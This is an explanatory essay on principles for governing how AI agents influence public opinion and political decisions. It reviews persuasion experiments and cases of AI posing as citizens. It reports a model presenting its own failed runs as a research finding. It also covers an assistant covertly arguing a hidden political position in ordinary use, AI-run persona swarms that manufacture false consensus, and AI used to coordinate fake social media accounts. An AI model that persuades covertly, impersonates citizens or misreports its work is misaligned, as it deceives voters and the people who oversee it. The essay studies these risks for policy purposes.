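# Ethical principles for governing how AI agents influence public opinion and political decisions

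## AI agents and the ways they reach politics

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps and adjusts its plan as it goes. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. People use agents mainly for coding, research and office work. The same abilities let an agent discuss an election with a voter, run a social media account that looks like a voter's, file an objection with a council, or sort the objections the council receives. Ethical principles for agents' influence have to cover both public opinion, meaning what people believe and want on public questions, and political decisions, from a vote in parliament to a regulator's ruling on water heaters.

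### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory of earlier exchanges and cannot open a web page or send a letter. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software around it, which they call scaffolding. Some of this software gives the model information, such as the user's instructions, the contents of a web page, or an image of a screen. When the model's output contains a command to run a search or fill in a form, ordinary code carries it out. The rest of the software keeps records so that the model can use the results of earlier steps.

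The software gives the model the goal and the latest information, the model returns an action, and the software performs it and feeds back the result. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as done or a person steps in. A writer in Computer Weekly described an agent preparing an appeal against a British council tax band, the bracket that sets a household's local tax. The agent looked up numbers of bedrooms on websites and researched how best to argue the case to the Valuation Office Agency, which assigns the bands. It would then have drafted and submitted the letter without further help from the writer.

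Researchers disagree about where an ordinary program ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for including a product, without trying to settle that question. The product must work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, use outside tools at least three times unaided), change things beyond the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The index covers thirty widely used products that met these requirements and some practical criteria at the end of 2025: twelve chat applications with tools attached, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and thirteen platforms for automating business work. It uses words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention.

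A chatbot that only converses would not qualify for the index, because it changes nothing outside the conversation. Principles for governing AI's political influence should still cover it, because a conversation can change how someone votes and people often use agents through a chat window.

### Principals and the two kinds of autonomy

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Social scientists have long used the term for people who rely on brokers, insurance agents or elected officials. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, apply it to software, where the human stays the principal while the agent exercises delegated authority. They would ask of any online action which agent took it, for whom, who authorised it, and exactly what the authorisation covered. They also note that the comparison with human agents is imperfect, because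 a company typically builds and manages the software, so someone other than the principal shapes how it behaves. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all thirty products depend on just three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One company's decision about how its model should handle a political question can therefore affect many principals at once.

AI agents with different principals can give a voter the same text. A voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates is its principal, but if a campaign sends an agent to talk to that voter, the campaign is the principal.

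Task autonomy is the ability to carry out a given task without supervision, while role autonomy is the ability to fill a whole position, including choosing which tasks to take on. An agent with task autonomy that is told to write to every councillor about a bus route will find the addresses and send the letters. An agent with role autonomy that is running a transport campaign would choose to focus on the bus route itself. The difference is one of degree, and Staufer and colleagues draw on a scale that ranks systems by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The distinction matters for assigning blame because, when an agent has only task autonomy, a person chose the task, and an investigator can at least try to find out who.

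### What agents can do in December 2026

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has grown fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The next model in the same series reached about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

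Models' judgment has lagged behind their other skills. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

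Office work shows the same split. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models its own tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Epoch did hand over one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

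Newer models have not closed the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work", but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed. He judged Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps that are no longer simple errors. Both assessments fit a system with high task autonomy but limited role autonomy. Such a system can work alone for a long time, but a person still has to choose the work and, where quality depends on judgment, check it.

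Much political work can be done to a lower standard than Epoch's. A council has to read a resident's objection even if it is poorly structured. A false persona on a forum only has to pass for an ordinary member of the public, and ordinary people write carelessly. The employee standard is sensible for an agent inside a government office, but it is a poor guide to how much influence agents can have outside one.

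### Four routes into politics

AI agents can influence politics by talking with citizens. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans asked chatbots about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting even if nobody intended to influence them.

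Agents can also pose as citizens. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes India's 2024 general election as a case where AI-run personas operated on an unprecedented scale to shape how people saw candidates and parties. He then imagines a European referendum in 2029 in which AI personas posing as mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers argue across thousands of forums until their side looks like the majority. The Indian case is evidence that somebody used the method, but not that it worked. This route differs from the others because it makes a view seem widely held. A reader who resists every argument may still give way because so many neighbours seem to agree.

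The council tax appeal is an example of a third route, in which an agent submits something to a public body for a citizen. The Computer Weekly writer said it took one click and cost about 12p. Such cheap help lets people claim benefits and voice opinions when they would otherwise have given up. It also sends public bodies more submissions than they can readily handle, which researchers call agentic flooding. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. They attribute most of the flooding to language models that make text easy to produce, so flooding by agents proper may have barely begun. The surges include freedom of information requests, responses to planning consultations and civil court claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services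 with AI generated communications*.

Finally, agents can work for officials. A benefits office with a backlog, for example, might have an agent read each application first. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists correspondence and the evaluation of applications among the jobs that governments could hand to AI, and warns of bias, results that are hard to explain and dependence on one supplier. Such an agent can shape a decision without persuading the public, by how it ranks applications or what it leaves out of a summary. Existing tests offer little help to officials who want to check an agent before using it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) surveys more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and finds no single benchmark that meets all of its criteria for public bodies.

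A single campaign can use more than one route. In June 2025, the air pollution regulator for much of Southern California considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by GovTech, reports that more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The regulator's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. The platform helped residents who wanted to send a message submit their views, but someone impersonated those who were unaware of it. Five replies are too few to show which was more common, and it remains unclear how the campaign used AI. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. Insiders thought the emails had almost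 certainly played a part, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any such rule in court.

Arguments about all four routes use the terms "persuasion" and "manipulation". Persuasion is changing what someone thinks by giving reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can assess. A canvasser or an AI agent that shows a homeowner what a new furnace would cost is persuading. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding itself or by bypassing a person's judgment. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. For example, choosing a true fact because the listener is frightened counts as manipulation on some accounts but not on others.

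### Principles, rules and measures

A principle sets a standard without specifying how to meet it. For example, people should be able to tell when a machine is addressing them about politics. A rule applies the principle to particular parties in particular circumstances. California's Bot Act of 2019, for instance, requires automated online accounts to be identified as bots if someone uses them to influence people on political or commercial matters. A measure enforces the rule by detecting breaches or making them harder. Altman proposes watermarks in AI-generated content and independent audits of algorithms. Komaitis and Chowdhury point to proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, that would tie an agent's identity to proof of who authorised it.

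Distinguishing the principle, the rule and the measure helps a drafter see where a scheme fails. The Bot Act's rule needs work because it applies to automated accounts, so it seems not to cover a letter that software composes and a resident sends from her own address, even though the principle might well cover it. The Californian regulator did have a measure, which was to write to the supposed senders, but too few replied to support any conclusion. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the thirty agents they studied do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Somebody would therefore have to change those default settings or catch breaches of a disclosure rule. Better technology will not make up for a missing principle. A perfect credential would identify the agent behind a message and the person behind the agent, but it would not show whether they had done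 anything wrong.

A drafter first estimates how much influence each route gives, because banning something harmless restricts political speech for no gain. Next, the drafter judges which kinds of influence are wrong. The size of the effect does not settle this, since good arguments can change opinion more than a lie does. The drafter then looks for what rival parties can agree to, as each will have to live under the principle when its opponents hold power. After that, the drafter writes the principle, assigns responsibility among the principal, the company that built the model and whoever deployed the agent, and finally considers enforcement. If nobody can check compliance, the drafter has to revise the wording.

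## Estimating how far a conversation with an AI moves political opinion

Opinions change for many reasons, so asking people what they think after they talk to a chatbot is not enough to show its effect. Suppose a hundred people discuss rent control with an AI and their average support rises by ten points. Some of the rise may come from that week's news, or from answering the same question twice. In an experiment, researchers ask everyone's opinion, then randomly assign some people to an AI that argues for rent control and the rest to a control conversation about, say, gardening. Everyone then answers the question again. The news and the repeated question affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the argument. If the first group ends at an average of 60 out of 100 and the second at 52, the effect is eight points.

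Researchers report effects in several easily confused units. An effect in points on a scale from 0 to 100 is a change in the average answer, so a ten-point effect can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. An effect in percentage points of support is a change in the share of people on one side. Effects can also be reported in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of answers in a group, which allows comparison between questions with different scales. Each estimate also has a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out that the conversation had no effect.

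The best estimates come from five sets of experiments published since late 2025. The effects range from about one percentage point to more than twenty, mainly because some researchers arranged the political conversations themselves and others did not.

### The effect of a single conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and language models. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Across the versions tested, the average effect on participants' opinions was 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale.

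Conversing with an AI seems to move opinion more than reading its arguments does. Reading a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved it by about three points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message in two American studies, but those studies were much smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

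Opinions of presidential candidates can be harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and the model had more effect on that candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Effects averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, Smithsonian Magazine reported, and also reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal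 to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason for the smaller effect in the American presidential race is that most voters already knew a lot about Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so ignorance of its purpose cannot explain the effects.

The advertising figures in that comparison came from other studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested an advertisement and chatbots in the same experiment. They recruited 19,145 people over two rounds and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first round, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents, while others discussed the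 question with a chatbot. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4) and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest (18.8).

On a second issue, opposition to a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues had to adjust a figure from an earlier study. Both comparisons also compare a short video with a much longer conversation, typically seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The participants were survey-takers who had agreed to have that conversation, whereas an advertisement can reach people who never agreed to discuss politics.

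Advertisements may be a weak benchmark. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had a record of changing minds. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions, or canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

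| Persuader | Number | Effect on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. Their gain of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance. No debater, tournament entrant or member of the public did reliably better than the AI. The setting suited the AI, since everyone had to type and nobody could paste in prepared text. A canvasser's usual strengths may lie in speaking to people face to face.

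A separate test measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Much of the effect on opinion then fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in the candidate experiment. The longest follow-up, by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026, reached people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A conversation in the last week of a campaign therefore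 matters far more to the result than the same conversation months earlier.

### Why the number of claims matters

Giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, although popular worries about AI persuasion centre on machines that know a person's weak points. The methods ranged from adding the person's stated reasons to the instructions to training on age, gender, party and ideology. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

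The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than that simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

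Training also affects how persuasive a model is. Models whose initial training used ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available Llama models and made one small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A principle that binds only the largest AI companies would not cover others who use this method with freely available models.

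The contest with human experts tests more directly why volume matters. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. So the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep its messages to roughly the debaters' length. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants also said they had learned less and found the AI's arguments weaker, but they rated it as more human.

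The slowed AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, and it could have done so in thousands of conversations at once. A limit on speed or length would remove its advantage in each conversation but not its ability to hold many at once. Emphasizing information also doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction about information from the 2025 experiments and found no overall gain. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the effect dropped from 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to 12.7 with that one.

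### Persuasion and accuracy

A model that makes more claims also gets a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the study, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to focus on information. Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers estimated that a system combining every persuasive technique would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate,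 compared with 16% for the average version.

The false claims may not be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful earlier conversations raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points without changing persuasiveness. The errors seem to be a by-product of saying so much so quickly. Honest advocates would therefore lose little persuasiveness by following a principle that requires accuracy.

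Listeners cannot reliably enforce such a principle. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model matters, but listeners usually don't make that choice. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on those who build and deploy the systems.

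Errors can also be more common on one side. In the candidate experiment, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though all were instructed to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". One campaign could therefore break an accuracy rule more often than its rival even if both gave their AI the same instructions.

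### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk with an AI that was instructed to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image tools, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants about a month to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

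For eight weeks, one group used an assistant that followed a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. This is stealth persuasion, in which an assistant argues for a position during ordinary use without saying so. The assistant was to raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A control group used the same assistant without the instruction. A third group also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

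The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. By that measure, stealth persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is compatible with no effect, and the overt conversation had an effect of 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

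The same two models had larger effects in a separate test, where a single overt conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion either. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to defend social media's effect on mental health to some participants and to give others a balanced account. The hidden advocacy moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations.

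The stealth assistant had few opportunities to discuss basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it connects with so many everyday subjects, yet it came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the topic at least once.

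A simple sum shows how much of the gap comes from people the message never reached. If the other 40% were unaffected, the whole effect came from the 60%, and the effect per exposed person was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues calculate 0.068 because they count only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction made such conversations 51 percentage points more common. On either figure, someone who encountered the message moved less than a fifth as far as someone who had the overt conversation.

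The amount of persuasive text in each conversation explains much of the remaining difference between the overt and stealth effects. The stealth messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, placed inside an answer about something else, compared with 212 words from the AI in the overt chat. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Timing also makes the overt conversation look more effective, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas a stealth message might have been weeks old. The stealth effect was 0.099 among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the survey. The researchers did not assign people to that group at random, so this is only weak evidence that some of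 the effect had faded before other participants took the survey.

### How many people a persuader has to reach

A second sum turns these results into a comparison between strategies. If one overt conversation is worth 21 points among those who have it, a campaign that gets a share of voters to have it moves the whole electorate by 21 times that share. To equal a stealth effect of 1 point on everybody, it has to reach

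1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048, or about 5% of voters.

The interval around the 1-point estimate includes zero, so the true break-even share could also be zero. At the top of the interval, 3.7 points, the share would be about 18%. The calculation also assumes that voters recruited by a campaign would respond like paid participants who had used the assistant for three months, an assumption that favors the campaign.

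It is uncertain whether anyone could reach 5%. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. On their own platform, the midterms came up in about 0.7% of conversations. A small share of conversations can include a much larger share of voters, because frequent users have many conversations. The participants averaged about 64 each over the eight weeks, or roughly one conversation about the midterms for every two people. However, a few enthusiasts probably accounted for many of these, and people who follow politics closely tend to have the firmest opinions.

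An assistant that tries harder to create openings for persuasion risks being noticed, as xAI's chatbot Grok was when it raised South African politics in unrelated conversations in 2025. Even with a more restrained assistant, the stealth group was somewhat more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent to manipulation. The evidence for that is thin, however, because the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages.

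### What these experiments cannot show

None of the five designs tested persuasion for longer than eight weeks, so none can show what happens when someone consults the same assistant for years and slowly adopts its assumptions about which questions matter. The effects on one topic showed no sign of accumulating over eight weeks, but that finding doesn't cover children who grow up with an assistant.

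None of the experiments involved an AI that people were attached to. The persuaders were either strangers or an assistant that participants had used for a few months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that their results may not hold for persuaders the audience already trusts. An AI companion that someone confides in every night might influence them more like a friend than a stranger.

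Each participant also heard only one side from one AI, while a voter in a real campaign hears from several rival persuaders. Opposing AIs might cancel each other out, in which case the single-conversation figures would be far too high for a contested election. Alternatively, the AI that speaks first or more often might win.

None of these studies measured actual votes. The candidate experiment recorded what people said about Harris and Trump, and the 21-point effect concerned a ballot proposal that did not exist. The £1 donations were real, but giving away part of a windfall is easier than voting against one's party. A field experiment on votes would raise an ethical problem, since a large enough one could change who wins.

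### What a drafter should assume

A drafter should assume that an AI can change a willing listener's mind on a policy question, and do so better than most professional persuaders, at least in writing. A reasonable estimate is a shift of ten points on a 0–100 scale in the hour after the conversation. About a third of that shift is likely to remain after a month, and perhaps a seventh after five to ten months. For opinions of a famous candidate, two to four points is a safer starting estimate.

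The number of people who have these conversations should get at least as much attention as the strength of the argument, so the principles should also cover product design. Velez and colleagues added a news story and suggested topics that did not argue for anything, yet the share of people who encountered the hidden message almost doubled in three weeks. A company could keep every answer balanced and still decide, through its home page, what millions of people discuss. A principle that covers only the wording of answers would miss this, as well as campaigns that pay people to chat.

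Banning personalised messages would remove little of the persuasive effect, though personal data deserves protection for other reasons. Drafters would do better to work on an accuracy requirement, provided that it binds whoever builds or deploys the system and is enforced without relying on complaints from listeners.

For covert persuasion through a general assistant, it is sensible to assume a small effect, probably above zero, on issues where opinions are weakly held. A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum. A company could also go further than the researchers did by training a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions. None of the five studies tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so any threshold based on a measured effect needs a date and a requirement to repeat the measurement.

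## Estimating the effect of AI agents that pose as members of the public

The experiments on conversation measured how an argument affects the person who hears it. An AI agent that poses as a member of the public can also change what people believe about one another. A resident who sees forty neighbours object to a tram line will conclude that the line is unpopular, but if one operator runs all forty accounts, her conclusion has no basis. The evidence on this effect is much more limited than the evidence on conversation, and it comes from a campaign that people ran by hand in 2016, leaked company files, AI companies' reports on customers they banned, and laboratory games.

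### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps lasting identities and memory;
2. works toward shared goals while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
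4. needs very little human oversight; and
5. can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, mostly repeated one message until a platform's ranking software promoted it. The repetition made them fairly easy to spot. The accounts in a swarm of AI agents could each make a different point, answer replies, and stay consistent with what they posted a month earlier.

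A swarm can meet all five conditions without being malicious. For example, the personal assistants of a residents' association could meet them while openly coordinating the members' posts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that such tools could help people who lack time or fluency to take part in politics, provided that the tools disclose what they are and impersonate nobody. Anyone who copies the definition into a rule therefore has to add deception as a condition, or the rule will also cover the association.

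### How a swarm could manufacture agreement

Suppose an operator wants a town to believe that its residents oppose a tram. The operator first creates personas who seem unconnected, such as a shopkeeper, a nurse and a retired driver. A language model then words the same objection differently for each, so the shopkeeper worries about deliveries and the nurse about ambulances. The agents track which posts draw replies and likes, and write more of that kind. They can also like one another's posts, which makes the view look popular as well as common.

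The last step depends on how real people respond. Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. Some residents will start to doubt their support for the tram, others will keep quiet about it, and a few will repeat the objections in their own words. The result is synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a press release on the article, describes it as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can sway people even when they dispute the individual claims.

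Following the crowd is often sensible, which is why the trick could work on careful people. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the tram would hurt local shops, and believes that any neighbour who has looked into it is right 60% of the time. Each neighbour who independently says that it would hurt them multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. After five neighbours, the odds are

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

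If one operator wrote all five posts, and would have written them whatever the truth was, the posts are no evidence and her estimate should still be 50%. Her reasoning is correct, but it starts from the false belief that five people judged the question separately.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

The best-measured attempt to pose as members of the public predates language models. During the 2016 American presidential election, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. It estimated that at least 32 million users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the vote.

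Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, received about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

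The study has limits as a forecast. The researchers observed exposure and could not assign it at random, and 1% of their sample is about fifteen people, too few to show much about heavy exposure. Schroeder and colleagues add that the Russian operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited its speed and its scope for trial and error. AI loosens those staffing limits, but it doesn't increase the time people have to read.

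The size of the forum probably matters more than the quality of the writing. Forty personas would be a negligible share of a national feed, but added to a town forum with fifty active members, they would make up 44% of the participants. Eady and colleagues studied a national election on a very large platform, so their result is only weak reassurance about a planning dispute or a party branch's online group.

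### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells software for monitoring public opinion. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson released an archive of its internal files, which a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company advertised a "Smart Propaganda System" for following political debates and quickly producing tailored replies. According to the files, GoLaxy had assembled profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It had also identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts while promoting Beijing's view of Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and had recommended messages to exploit divisions in Taiwan before the 2024 election. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on any election.

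Experts disagree about how much this proves. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Benson said that cost, scale and human labour used to limit propaganda's reach and that "those limits no longer apply". Ohlberg's German Marshall Fund report, *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), used the same files along with Chinese procurement records and reached a more modest conclusion. It found that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating false personas on Facebook. The firm's fake accounts were at an early stage, and fully autonomous systems across the industry seemed to be mostly in testing. Detection by Western platforms had pushed GoLaxy from bulk automation toward imitating individual users, which is harder to catch but also harder to scale.

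Ohlberg's reading fits the evidence better. The Times could not tell from the files whether the system had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. Earlier, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently with little result. Companies that sell influence also have a reason to exaggerate what they can do. However, most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before agents could work alone for hours, so they are better evidence of demand than of what such a firm could do in December 2026. Ohlberg describes thousands of Chinese government bodies that already pay private firms to monitor opinion, and many of those firms also sell tools for steering it.

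### Campaigns that AI companies have caught

AI companies can observe some campaigns directly because the operators are their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that used Claude to direct more than a hundred social media accounts promoting its clients' political narratives. This is the closest of the reported cases to a swarm, because Claude coordinated the accounts as well as writing for them.

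Other operators used AI for narrower jobs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged a single influencer to keep criticising the United States. A few dozen admirers might well sway someone who makes a living from audience reactions, and the influencer would then pass the message on to real followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. Inventing or inflating expertise is a variant of the same method, since readers give extra weight to people who seem to know the subject.

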